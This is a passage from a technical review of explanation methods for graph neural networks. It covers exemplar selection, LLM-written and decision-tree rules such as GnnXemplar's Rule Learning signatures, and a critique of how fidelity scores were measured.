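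This example also shows the limits of a guarantee they prove. If contributions change by at most L per unit of distance, the average over the chosen nodes should differ from the class average by at most L times the largest gap. Here L is 1 and the gap is 2.1, but the error is 2.8. The proof assumes that each chosen node is the nearest choice for an equal share of the class. In the example, a and e are each the nearest choice for three nodes, counting themselves, and g only for itself. Weighting the three chosen nodes by these numbers gives an average of 5.4, and the error is then well within the bound. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) extends Kim and colleagues' method by attaching a weight to each prototype, and GRAFT could do something similar.

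Sahoo and Mishra's main reason for using farthest-point sampling is that it always returns the same nodes for a fixed model. Random draws gave explanations that changed so much between runs that they are hard to trust. In Cora, the overlap of 0.19 means that two lists of 20 features for the same class shared only about six. In CiteSeer, the lists shared about four.

Any procedure without a random step is repeatable, even taking the first 10 nodes in the file. Repeatability does not make the list more accurate, and it can hide that other lists would do about as well. On Cora, lists with few features in common had an average fidelity of 0.776, which suggests that the network can use many different sets of words to recognise a subject. Repeating the random draw many times and reporting how often each feature appears would show this variety. Retraining the network can also change GRAFT's list,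 even with farthest-point sampling.

Sahoo and Mishra write that they adapted farthest-point sampling from GnnXemplar, but GnnXemplar uses reverse-neighbour coverage. Their comparison therefore does not test GnnXemplar's selection method.

The choice of nodes has a more obvious effect in graph condensation, the task Bonsai was designed for, which shrinks the graphs used for training. In *Position*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared Bonsai with random choice and with herding, which picks nodes whose average matches the average of their class. They shrank each graph to 0.5 per cent of its size and trained Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network on what remained.

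| Graph | Random | Herding | Bonsai | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 39.9% | 45.6% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| Flickr (online photographs) | 44.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 50.9% |

On Cora, Bonsai's accuracy was more than twice that of random selection. On Flickr, random nodes came within about six percentage points of the full graph's accuracy, which left little room for a better choice to help. The Cora result doesn't isolate the effect of node choice, because Bonsai also keeps a pruned version of the exemplars' surroundings.

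### Typical nodes and class boundaries

One objection to almost any method that looks for typical nodes is that such nodes show little about where one class ends and another begins. Suppose a, b and c belong to one class, d, e and f belong to another, and the exemplars are b and e. One network might switch from the first class to the second at 2.5 and another at 4.5. Both classify all six nodes the same way and have the same exemplars, but they classify a new node at 3 differently. Someone who judged by the nearest exemplar would put the boundary at 3.5, which is wrong for both networks. Showing c and d as well would at least make it clear that the boundary is between 2.1 and 5.

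Bien and Tibshirani regard this as a difference in purpose. Methods that shrink a training set for a nearest-neighbour classifier tend to keep points near the boundaries, because those points determine the classifier's decisions. Their method keeps points from regions where one class dominates, and leaves out any handwritten 7 that looks too much like a 1. This is reasonable for showing what a typical 7 looks like, but less suitable for explaining why a network classified a particular 7 as a 1.

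*HERALD* (Chakraborty, Saha and Bej, 2026) argues that Bonsai's coverage rule may under-represent boundary nodes, especially on heterophilous graphs. Bonsai's embedding averages over neighbours, so a node surrounded by its own class and a node between two classes can end up with similar embeddings. If Bonsai then keeps only one of them, the condensed graph loses the distinction.

HERALD keeps most of Bonsai's procedure, including the storage limit and the PageRank pruning, but ranks nodes by a weighted sum of three scores:

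- **Prototype score:** the cosine similarity between the node's features and the average for its class.
- **Boundary score:** the share of the node's neighbours in the graph that have a different label.
- **Local dimension score:** an estimate of how many directions the data vary in around the node. The estimate is high when the node's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away.

The weights depend on the share of links that join different classes. On Roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, this share is 97 per cent, and the formula gives weights of about 40, 40 and 20 per cent. On Cora, Chakraborty and colleagues measured a share of 0.2 per cent, which gives weights of 77, 3 and 20 per cent. Sahoo and Mishra report a share of 19 per cent for Cora, which would raise the boundary weight from 3 to 11 per cent.

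The table gives the average accuracy of networks trained on the condensed graphs. GCN is Kipf and Welling's network, and H2GCN is designed for heterophilous graphs. The homophilous graphs are Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed, and the heterophilous ones are Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings and two graphs of Wikipedia pages.

| Graphs and network | Size kept | Bonsai | HERALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophilous, GCN | 0.01% | 53.8% | 62.1% |
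| | 0.5% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| | 3% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Homophilous, H2GCN | 0.01% | 55.3% | 36.7% |
| | 0.5% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| | 3% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Heterophilous, GCN | 0.01% | 35.1% | 34.1% |
| | 0.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| | 3% | 36.5% | 38.6% |
| Heterophilous, H2GCN | 0.01% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| | 0.5% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| | 3% | 48.6% | 51.4% |

On heterophilous graphs, HERALD beat Bonsai in 15 of 16 combinations of network and size, usually by one to three percentage points. On homophilous graphs the two were close, except at the smallest size, where HERALD did much better with GCN and much worse with H2GCN.

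The results on heterophilous graphs are consistent with boundary nodes helping, but feature selection could also explain them. HERALD keeps different features from Bonsai, preferring those that separate the classes well. Chakraborty and colleagues credit feature selection for HERALD's large lead with GCN at the smallest size, because it let HERALD fit more nodes into the same space. Since the comparison changes both the features and the nodes, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the nodes.

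The boundary score also does not measure how close a node is to a network's decision boundary. In Roman-empire, almost every word gets a high score because it is next to words with other grammatical roles. A verb between a noun and an adverb scores 1 even if a trained network classifies it as a verb with high confidence.

Any lesson for GnnXemplar is therefore an inference. HERALD scores nodes by their original features and true labels before a network is trained, and its evaluation tests whether a new network can learn from the result. If including boundary nodes helps a network learn, it might also help a person learn to predict the network's decisions. The most relevant nodes for that person would be those whose two highest class scores are nearly equal, because they are close to the trained network's decision boundary whatever their neighbours' labels.

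## From a representative node to a stated rule

An exemplar alone does not show which of its properties matter. Paper A in the four-paper graph, for example, contains "backpropagation" and is also next to another paper that contains it, and either fact could explain its class. Armgaan and colleagues therefore give each exemplar a signature, a true-or-false rule meant to describe the exemplar and the nodes it represents.

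A signature can combine conditions on a node's features, its links and the classes of its neighbours. An invented example describes a group of fraudulent accounts: the average transfer is below $100, the account makes more than 10 transfers a week, and most of its neighbours make transfers at a different rate. The explanation for a class joins its signatures with OR, so a node fits the class if at least one signature is true of it. A class can then contain several kinds of node, each with its own rule.

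### How a language model writes a signature

There are far too many possible rules to try them all, so Armgaan and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, propose them. For each exemplar, the procedure is:

1. Draw 50 nodes at random from the exemplar's reverse neighbours and 50 from outside that group. Use 30 of each to develop the rule and 20 of each to check it.
2. Give the language model a summary of the nodes and ask for a Python function that returns true for nodes in the group and false for the others.
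3. Run the function, show the language model the nodes it got wrong, and ask what to change.
4. Ask for a revised function, and repeat until it is right about 95 per cent of the checking nodes or five rounds have passed.
5. Have the language model translate the function into English.

Writing the rule as code means that anyone can run it on a node and get a definite answer. The summary contains three kinds of information:

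- the node's own features, which are words in some graphs and numbers in others
- the share of each predicted class among the nodes one hop away, and among those two hops away
- for each feature, the average distance from the exemplar to the nodes inside the group and to those outside it

The summary gives shares instead of listing neighbours, so it stays short even for a node with thousands of links. The distances hint at which features are relevant. If a feature differs from the exemplar's by as much inside the group as outside, it probably contributes little to the embedding. A smaller difference inside the group does not prove that the feature contributes, because a word can be common in a group of papers on one subject even if the network gives it no weight.

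Many exemplars have too few reverse neighbours for this plan. The average is five when k is 5, and even an exemplar with ten would leave only four for checking.

The choice of outside nodes also matters. Armgaan and colleagues define a signature as a formula that should be true when the network predicts the exemplar's class, but in their prompt they ask for one that separates the exemplar's reverse neighbours from other nodes, some of which may belong to the same class. In Questions, where 97 per cent of users are in the active class, 50 outside nodes drawn from the whole training set would nearly all be active. A rule for one group of active users would then describe how that group differs from other active users, which may not help distinguish active users from inactive ones. The published rule for active users, that most users within two hops are also active, does not look like the result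 of such a comparison, so the actual sampling may have been different.

### The Rule Learning signatures

Armgaan and colleagues print the full code for one class, Rule Learning, in TAGCora, a version of Cora that includes each paper's title and abstract. The class has two exemplars, and each signature awards points as follows:

| Points | Signature 1 | Signature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 if the text contains | "ILP", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space" | "logic program", "inductive logic programming" or "ilp" |
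| 0.3 if the share of Rule Learning papers one hop away is above | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 if the share of Rule Learning papers two hops away is above | 80% | 50% |

ILP stands for inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples. A signature is true if its points add up to at least 0.5, and the code assigns a paper to Rule Learning if either signature is true. The table below shows the code applied to three invented papers.

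| Paper | Keyword | Rule Learning share, one hop | Rule Learning share, two hops | Signature 1 | Signature 2 | Rule Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | "hypothesis space" | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Q | none | 75% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| R | none | 100% | 45% | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |

The code is simpler than its point system makes it look. A paper qualifies if it contains a keyword or meets both neighbour conditions. Any paper that meets the neighbour conditions of signature 1 also meets those of signature 2, and several keywords are redundant. Ignoring capitalisation, the two signatures together reduce to one rule: a paper qualifies if its text contains "logic program", "ilp", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space", or if more than 70 per cent of the papers one hop away and more than half of those two hops away are in Rule Learning.

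The published English summary differs from the code. It requires "a large majority" of neighbours at both distances, which most readers would not take to include Q's 60 per cent. It also leaves out the terms "logic program" and "ilp", so a paper that mentions logic programs once and has no neighbours in Rule Learning meets the code's test but not the summary's. The code also accepts a paper that contains the algebra term "nilpotent", because the letters "ilp" occur in it. A score obtained by running the code therefore does not directly apply to the summary.

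Paper P shows another weakness in the code, which puts P in Rule Learning because of the phrase "hypothesis space", even if most of P's neighbours are Theory papers. That phrase is common in learning theory, and in a GNN, enough neighbours of another class might outweigh it.

### Explaining predictions by other predictions

The neighbour conditions use the classes that the network predicts for the neighbours, which makes the explanation partly circular. In the four-paper graph, the condition "most of its neighbours are predicted to be about neural networks" explains the prediction for A by those for B and C, and the prediction for C by those for A and B. It also wrongly includes D, whose only neighbour, C, is predicted to be about neural networks. A condition on the neighbours' words, such as "most of its neighbours contain 'backpropagation'", avoids both problems. It does not rely on predictions,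 and it excludes D because C does not contain the word.

Circularity also makes agreement with the network less informative. Suppose ten papers cite only each other and contain none of the keywords. The Rule Learning code is true of all ten if the network puts them in Rule Learning, and false of all ten if it puts them in Theory. The code agrees with the network in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Applying the code to a new paper also requires first getting the network's predictions for the papers around it.

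Such rules can be defended because a neighbour's predicted class summarises its features and surroundings, which do affect the node's embedding. In TAGCora, the keywords also give the rules a basis that doesn't depend on the predictions. If most of a paper's neighbours are in Rule Learning because they contain the keywords, a reader can trace the explanation back to their text.

BA-Shapes has no features, so its rules have no such starting point. Under the published rules, the tip of a house is linked to two middle nodes and nothing else. A middle node is linked to one tip, one base node, the other middle node and at most two nodes outside the house. A base node is linked to one middle node and one other base node. These rules define the classes in terms of each other, and none is much use alone, but someone who reads all three can draw the house.

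### The rule for inactive users

In Questions, the English rule for inactive users requires that at least half of a user's immediate neighbours be inactive and that the user have a feature profile "closely matching the exemplar node 11757". A reader can't tell from this which features have to match or how closely. Looking up user 11757 would not help much, because the features are mostly averages of word vectors computed from the text of the user's profile. A single number in such an average has no meaning a person could recognise.

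The published prompts show one round of revision for this exemplar. They appear to be abridged, as they include only three of each user's 301 features. The third feature of user 11757 is 3.95, and all of this user's immediate neighbours are inactive. The language model's first draft of the rule was true if a user's third feature was above 3.0 and at least half of the user's immediate neighbours were inactive. This draft correctly rejected every user outside the group but accepted only 46 per cent of those inside. One of the two group members in the original prompt failed it because that user's third feature was 0.05.

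The language model then produced advice to raise the neighbour threshold from 50 to 70 per cent, on the grounds that the draft was too lenient. This could not have helped, because the draft had accepted no outsiders and a stricter condition cannot make it accept more members of the group. The feedback prompt listed two members that the draft had missed, both with a third feature of about 0.6. All the immediate neighbours of one of them were inactive, so removing the feature condition would have corrected that error. The final English rule still uses 50 per cent. What the rule revealed about the network came from its condition on neighbours.

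Better wording would not solve the problem of unreadable features. Sahoo and Mishra report the same limitation in GRAFT, whose written rules are less informative when features have names like "word_42". For Questions, an explanation could show excerpts from the profiles of user 11757 and several of its reverse neighbours, if the text is available. The reader would have to work out what the profiles have in common, but would at least be able to read them.

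### One attempt or several

Armgaan and colleagues tested whether revision helps by comparing the full procedure with a single request to the language model for a rule. The rules from a single request matched the network's predictions noticeably less often on every dataset, and their quality varied more between runs.

This shows that the full procedure is better than a single attempt, but the feedback may not be the reason, because up to five attempts, with a check after each, also give more chances to find a good rule. Suppose a rule is right about 90 per cent of all nodes. It has a 22 per cent chance of being right about at least 38 of 40 randomly chosen checking nodes, which is the 95 per cent needed to stop. With five such rules, independent and each checked on fresh nodes, the chance that at least one passes is 72 per cent. A fairer comparison would be with the best of five separate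 one-shot rules, chosen by their accuracy on the checking nodes. If revision still did better, the difference could be attributed to the feedback.

Armgaan and colleagues varied the number of nodes used for feedback on WikiCS and Questions and got the best results with 20 of each kind. The rules were worse with 100 or 200, which they attribute to the language model's difficulty in picking out the most important errors from so much data. They recommend 20 but list 50 as the setting for their main experiments.

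Google has since withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Flash, the language model used in GnnXemplar. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists May 24, 2025 as the retirement date of the first stable version, and Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists September 24, 2025 for the second. No published work seems to have rerun GnnXemplar with a newer model. The much stronger models now available would probably not recommend a stricter threshold for a rule that is already too strict, but they would still have to work with the same unreadable features.

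In GRAFT, the closest published work, Sahoo and Mishra used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the rules. The language model receives the 15 features with the largest estimated contributions to a class, writes a rule, and reviews it once against the same list. It starts from an estimate of what the network uses, whereas GnnXemplar's language model must infer this from examples. However, GRAFT's rules are not code, and no step checks them against the network's predictions.

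Sahoo and Mishra asked people to rate 34 of the rules from 1 to 5. Average scores for accuracy ranged from 4.38 to 4.79. More than 93 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5, so the ratings do little to separate good rules from mediocre ones. A person can also find a rule convincing because it fits the subject, whether or not the network follows it.

### Extracting rules without a language model

A decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can also produce rules. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LOGICXGNN*, use several of them to explain networks that classify whole graphs:

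1. They describe each node by the shape of its surroundings, ignoring features, and by whether a few numbers in its embedding exceed certain thresholds. A decision tree selects the numbers and thresholds by learning to reproduce the network's predictions. Each combination of a shape and a set of answers is called a predicate.
2. They record which predicates occur in each training graph that the network classifies correctly. Another tree learns to predict the class from this record. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the paths that lead to the same class are joined by OR.
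3. They translate the predicates into input features. If several predicates have the same shape, a further tree learns which features, at which positions in the shape, distinguish them.

In the small worked example, five graphs produce six predicates, and the final rule is that a graph has label 1 if it contains a node with exactly two links. Anyone can check this rule on a new graph without running the network. The extraction is deterministic, so repeating it on the same network gives the same rules.

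For node classification, Geng and colleagues suggest joining the predicates found in each class with OR, but they do not test this. On a citation network, the result could be a very long list, because two papers with many links seldom have neighborhoods of exactly the same shape.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, start from explanations of individual nodes. Their method works on Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), a GNN without functions such as ReLU between its rounds of message passing. Each word in each nearby paper then adds a fixed amount to each class score. For every paper, the method looks for a minimal sufficient set, a set of word occurrences that guarantees the predicted class even if any of the other words disappear, and from which no occurrence can be dropped. To test a set, it calculates the predicted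 class's worst-case lead over each rival:

worst-case lead = sum of the contributions in the set + sum of the negative contributions outside it

The method starts with all the words present, removes each occurrence in turn, and restores it if removing it makes the lead over any rival negative.

ReLU never changes anything in the toy network, so the same calculation works there. For paper C, the occurrences of "backpropagation" in A and B each add 0.75 to the lead of neural networks over genetic algorithms, and "chromosome" in D subtracts 0.75, so the actual lead is 0.75. Without either one of the "backpropagation" occurrences, the worst case is a tie. Cavalcante and Rocha accept ties, but if a tie counts as a failure, the minimal set consists of both occurrences.

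To generalise across papers, the researchers replaced each neighbour's identity with its distance, so C's explanation became "backpropagation, one hop away". They then trained a single decision tree with at most 12 levels to predict the class the network assigns from these conditions. Each path through the tree is a rule. For comparison, they ran LogicXGNN on the same networks.

| Graph | Rules, Cavalcante and Rocha | Rules, LogicXGNN | Nodes covered by top ten rules, Cavalcante and Rocha | Nodes covered by top ten rules, LogicXGNN |
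|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77 | 318 | 80% | 35% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 445 | 86% | 20% |
| Pubmed | 31 | 153 | 99% | 53% |

Even the shorter lists take effort to read. The 77 rules for Cora have about eight conditions each, or roughly 90 conditions per class. GnnXemplar, by contrast, summarizes the Rule Learning class in one sentence. The explanations of single papers are also long, with a median of 32 word occurrences on Cora and 292 on Pubmed.

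A minimal set can also depend on the order in which the method tries to drop words. Paper A and its neighbour B both contain "backpropagation", and either occurrence is enough to put A under neural networks. If the method tries to drop A's occurrence first, it keeps B's, and the explanation is "backpropagation, one hop away". If it tries B's first, the explanation is "backpropagation, in the paper itself". The decision tree receives only the explanation produced by the order used.

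The rules have their own circularity, because their conditions refer to words in a paper's minimal set, which the method computes only after the network has made its prediction. With two classes, the set contains only words that favour the predicted class. "Chromosome" occurs one hop from C but is not in C's set. If the network had predicted genetic algorithms for C, the set would have included "chromosome" and left out "backpropagation". The words in the set therefore partly reveal the prediction to the decision tree, and applying the rules to a new paper requires running the network on it first.

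A simpler alternative would be to train a small decision tree on the summaries that GnnXemplar gives its language model, using the words of neighbouring papers instead of their predicted classes. Armgaan and colleagues did not compare GnnXemplar with such a tree, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes beyond putting the rule into English.

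## Fidelity: what the score measures and what was found

Armgaan and colleagues test GnnXemplar's rules by comparing them with the network's predictions on test nodes. The rules agree with the network far more often than those of the older explainers the team tried. However, the main score combines two kinds of error, and it probably comes from a test in which members of a class are more common than in the graph itself.

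### Four measures of agreement

For each class, the rule either accepts or rejects a test node, and the network either puts the node in the class or doesn't. Armgaan and colleagues report four measures:

- **Fidelity:** the share of test nodes on which the rule and the network agree.
- **Precision:** of the nodes the rule accepts, the share that the network puts in the class.
- **Recall:** of the nodes the network puts in the class, the share that the rule accepts.
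- **F1:** 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

In the four-paper graph, the network puts A, B and C under neural networks. Two possible rules for that class have the same fidelity but make opposite mistakes:

| Rule | Accepts | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper contains "backpropagation" | A, B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
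| Most of its neighbours are predicted to be about neural networks | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

None of the four measures uses the true labels, so fidelity is separate from the network's accuracy. If D were really about neural networks, the network's prediction for D would be wrong, but a rule that accepted D would still score lower for disagreeing with the network.

Fidelity also differs from faithfulness. Suppose every paper containing "backpropagation" also contains "gradient", but the network gives "gradient" no weight. The rule "contains 'gradient'" would still get exactly the same four scores as the first rule in the table.

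Research on explaining single predictions often uses "fidelity" for tests that change the input, like those Christiansen and colleagues ran on ProtGNN. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) distinguishes Fid+, which removes the explanation from the graph, from Fid−, which keeps only the explanation. These tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they check how the network responds to a change. But removing parts of a graph can leave one unlike any in the training data, so a bad score may only mean that the network handles unfamiliar graphs badly. An explanation can also score well because it leaves out very little. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), one method scored 0.37 per cent on Fid−, where zero is ideal, with explanations that still contained many of the molecules' links.

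### Results on eight graphs

GnnXemplar's fidelity ranged from 0.78 on WikiCS to 0.93 on BA-Shapes.

| Graph | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 74% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer | 66% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| WikiCS | 78% | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 63% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Amazon-ratings | 46% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
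| Questions | 97% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper | 80% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| BA-Shapes | 96% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Fidelity and accuracy differ widely on Amazon-ratings, a graph of products whose classes are levels of average review score. The network misclassifies more than half of the products, but the rules usually predict the same class as the network does.

The fidelity scores for WikiCS and Amazon-ratings are similar, but the rules fail in different ways. On WikiCS, the network almost always puts the nodes that the rules accept in the class, but the rules miss 42 per cent of the nodes in the class. On Amazon-ratings, the rules wrongly accept nodes about as often as they miss them.

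Armgaan and colleagues also ran GnnXemplar on three kinds of network trained on TAGCora. These included GCN, Kipf and Welling's network, and GAT, a graph attention network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Network | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| GCN | 68.7% | 79.1% |
| GAT | 73.8% | 83.0% |

The method therefore doesn't depend on one network design, at least on this graph. The main comparison uses GAT for TAGCora and GCN for all the other graphs. GAT was chosen because earlier work on this dataset had used it, but it was also the most favourable of the three designs. GraphSAGE may have scored lowest because it keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours', which could make conditions on the neighbours' classes less informative, but one graph isn't enough to tell.

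### Why the older explainers failed

Armgaan and colleagues compared GnnXemplar with three explainers built for networks that classify whole graphs. GNNInterpreter constructs a typical graph for each class. GCNeuron looks for subgraph patterns that activate individual numbers in the network's embeddings. GLGExplainer collects explanations of single predictions, clusters them around prototypes, and fits a logical formula to the clusters. The first two do not produce formulas, so Armgaan and colleagues made one for each class by joining all its subgraphs with OR.

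| Graph | GNNInterpreter | GCNeuron | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | not applicable | 0.51 | no formula |
| Citeseer | 0.50 | 0.50 | no formula |
| WikiCS | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| ogbn-arxiv | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| Amazon-ratings | not applicable | 0.56 | no formula |
| Questions | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
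| Minesweeper | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

"Not applicable" means GNNInterpreter produced a graph, but nobody could test whether a node's surroundings matched it because the features are continuous. GLGExplainer trains a second model to imitate the network, then extracts a formula from that model. On three graphs, one of these steps failed.

Armgaan and colleagues adapted the task by treating each node's surroundings as a separate graph with the node's label. This may explain the low scores on BA-Shapes, where exact matching should be easy. The network has three layers, so each of these graphs reaches three links out from its central node. Every node in a house is within two links of the others, so the graphs for the tip, middle and base nodes all contain the whole house. A rule that tests for a house cannot tell these three classes apart unless the adaptation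 marks the central node, which Armgaan and colleagues do not mention.

The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how good GnnXemplar is. Newer rule extractors would be harder to beat. Cavalcante and Rocha report that their method's fidelity is up to 30.2 per cent higher than LogicXGNN's on node classification, but they did not compare it with GnnXemplar. LogicXGNN is also a weak baseline for this task, because its developers only sketched how to extend it to node classification.

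### Was half of each test in the class?

Many of the older explainers' scores are close to 0.50, which is what a rule that accepts every node, or none, would score if half of the test nodes belonged to the class. In a graph with six or seven classes, the average class has far fewer than half of the nodes, so Armgaan and colleagues appear to have tested each rule on equal numbers of members and non-members.

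GNNInterpreter's result on Citeseer is the best evidence that members make up half of the test. Its rules accept every member (recall 1.00) and one non-member for every member (precision 0.50). Those non-members are the only errors, and a fidelity of 0.50 means that errors make up half of the test, so members must make up the other half. Citeseer has six classes, so if the test had used all the nodes, rules that accepted everything would have had an average precision of about 0.17.

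GCNeuron's scores on Citeseer are consistent with the same interpretation. If its rules accepted everything for two of the six classes and nothing for the other four, the averages over the classes would be 0.17 for precision, 0.33 for recall, 0.22 for F1 and 0.50 for fidelity. This assumes equal numbers of positive and negative examples for each class, and counts precision as zero when a rule accepts nothing. The published figures are 0.16, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.50.

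GnnXemplar's own scores can be checked in a similar way. Take 100 members and 100 non-members of a WikiCS class. With a recall of 0.58, the rules accept 58 members, and with a precision of 0.98 they accept about one non-member. They are right about 58 members and 99 non-members, or 157 nodes out of 200, which gives 0.78. In general, with equal numbers:

fidelity = ½ + recall − recall / (2 × precision)

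The next table compares the published fidelity with the value this formula gives, and with the value the same precision and recall would give if the test had used all nodes and the class were of average size.

| Graph | Published fidelity | Implied by equal numbers | Implied by all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
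| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Questions | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Every value in the equal-numbers column is within about 0.03 of the published figure. The Questions and Minesweeper datasets can't be used to tell the two readings apart, because each has two classes, and the average share of two classes is always one half.

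This is still an inference. Armgaan and colleagues write only that they applied each formula to the test set, and GLGExplainer's scores don't fit the inference well. Its precision of 0.25 and recall of 0.49 on Minesweeper would imply a fidelity of about 0.01, but its fidelity score is 0.22. Their published code should show whether the inference is correct.

A balanced test would be reasonable. If the test used all the nodes of a graph with seven equal classes, a rule that rejected every node would score 0.86, higher than GnnXemplar's result on TAGCora. The same rule would score 0.50 if the test used equal numbers of nodes from inside and outside the class.

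However, a balanced test overstates the precision that a user of the rules would find. On TAGCora, the rules would accept 82 of 100 members and about 14 of 100 non-members, which gives the published precision of 0.85. But a class that contains one node in seven has 600 non-members for every 100 members. The rules would then accept 82 members and about 87 non-members, and precision would fall to about 0.49. Roughly half the papers that satisfied a rule would be ones the network puts in another class. The same calculation gives about 0.52 for Amazon-ratings, 0.79 for Citeseer and 0.84 for WikiCS.

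### Covered nodes that the rules miss

GnnXemplar adds exemplars until they cover 95 per cent of the training nodes, yet on WikiCS the rules accept only 58 per cent of the test nodes in a class. The figures can differ this much because the method measures coverage before the language model writes the rules. A node counts as covered if an exemplar is among its five nearest neighbours, even if that exemplar's signature doesn't hold for the node.

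Still, the gap is larger than the method's targets would suggest. A signature that reaches the 95 per cent target correctly classifies at least 38 of its 40 checking nodes. Even if it wrongly rejected two members of the exemplar's group, it would accept the other 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent. If every signature did this well on new nodes, and every class had 95 per cent coverage, recall would be at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

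Many signatures probably fell short, either because the five rounds ran out before they reached the target or because they fitted the few nodes used to check them but failed on others. The prompt may contribute, since the language model is instructed to make each rule specific to the exemplar and its group, which favours narrow rules. For example, the first draft for inactive users in Questions accepted no outsiders but missed more than half of the group. Some small classes may also have had much less than 95 per cent coverage.

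Armgaan and colleagues propose, as one intended use, explaining the prediction for a new node by citing the signature of the exemplar it most resembles. Low recall undermines this use. For 42 per cent of the nodes that the network puts in a WikiCS class, every signature for that class is false, so the explanation would cite a signature that is false of the node.

### Scoring what the reader sees

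Fidelity can also be misleading if researchers score something other than the explanation they show. Geng and colleagues found this problem in GraphTrail and GLGExplainer. Both methods translate a graph into a list of internal concepts and fit a formula to the list. The published fidelity measures the formula, but readers see a subgraph drawn to represent each concept, and that subgraph may not match the graphs that contain the concept.

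Their alternative, data-grounded fidelity, applies the displayed explanation to each test graph. A prediction counts as correct only if the rule for the class the network predicted is true and the rules for all other classes are false. The score also weights the classes so that rare ones are not neglected.

| Dataset | GraphTrail, formula over concepts | GraphTrail, displayed subgraphs | LogicXGNN, displayed explanation |
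|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (synthetic) | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| BBBP (crossing the blood-brain barrier) | 97% | 50% | 85% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules that cause mutations) | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 69% | 60% | 74% |
| IMDB (actors who appear together) | 67% | 35% | 74% |

On BBBP, none of GraphTrail's displayed subgraphs was a valid piece of any molecule in the data. GraphTrail writes a rule for only one of the two classes and assigns everything else to the other. A rule that no molecule can satisfy therefore gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, so its score is exactly 50 per cent when the classes have equal weight.

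Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a programming error. GraphTrail's code combines two copies of a computation tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers. It wrongly treats both as listing the nodes in the same order, which puts atoms in impossible places, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring. A comment in the code already marks this step as incorrect. Fixing it might recover much of the lost fidelity, so the BBBP result reflects a flaw in this program more than a weakness in explaining networks with computation trees.

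The comparison also favours LogicXGNN somewhat. Its conditions can be met by either an exact match or a learned rule about features, while the other two methods need an exact match. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several decision tree depths.

GnnXemplar does not have this fault, because its Python code runs directly on a summary of each node. But readers are more likely to use the English version, which can differ from the code, as it does for Rule Learning. In a comparable test, people or a second language model would apply the English rules to test nodes without seeing the code.

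Requiring exactly one rule to be true of each node could lower GnnXemplar's scores considerably. If the balanced reading is right, a TAGCora rule is true of about 14 per cent of the papers outside its class. Each paper is outside six of the seven classes, so on average almost one wrong rule would be true of it. If these errors were independent, only about a third of the papers would satisfy the right rule and no other. The real figure could be higher, because the errors may be concentrated in a few ambiguous papers.

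### Word frequencies as a baseline

An explanation can get a high score by describing the data well, even if it uses no information about the network. Sahoo and Mishra tested this with GRAFT's lists of important features. As a baseline that uses the labels but not the network, they listed the features with the highest average value among the training nodes of each class. For a citation graph, these are the most common words in each subject.

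They then measured accuracy when the network received only the top 20 features for each class.

| Graph | GRAFT | Most frequent features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
| Coauthor-CS (researchers who write together) | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Computers (products bought together) | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| Squirrel (linked Wikipedia pages) | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

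On Cora the frequent words did almost as well as GRAFT's, and on Coauthor-CS they did slightly better. The two methods were even closer when Sahoo and Mishra removed the top features instead of keeping them, with losses of accuracy that differed by at most 0.04. On Coauthor-CS and Squirrel, removing the frequent features lowered accuracy more than removing GRAFT's.

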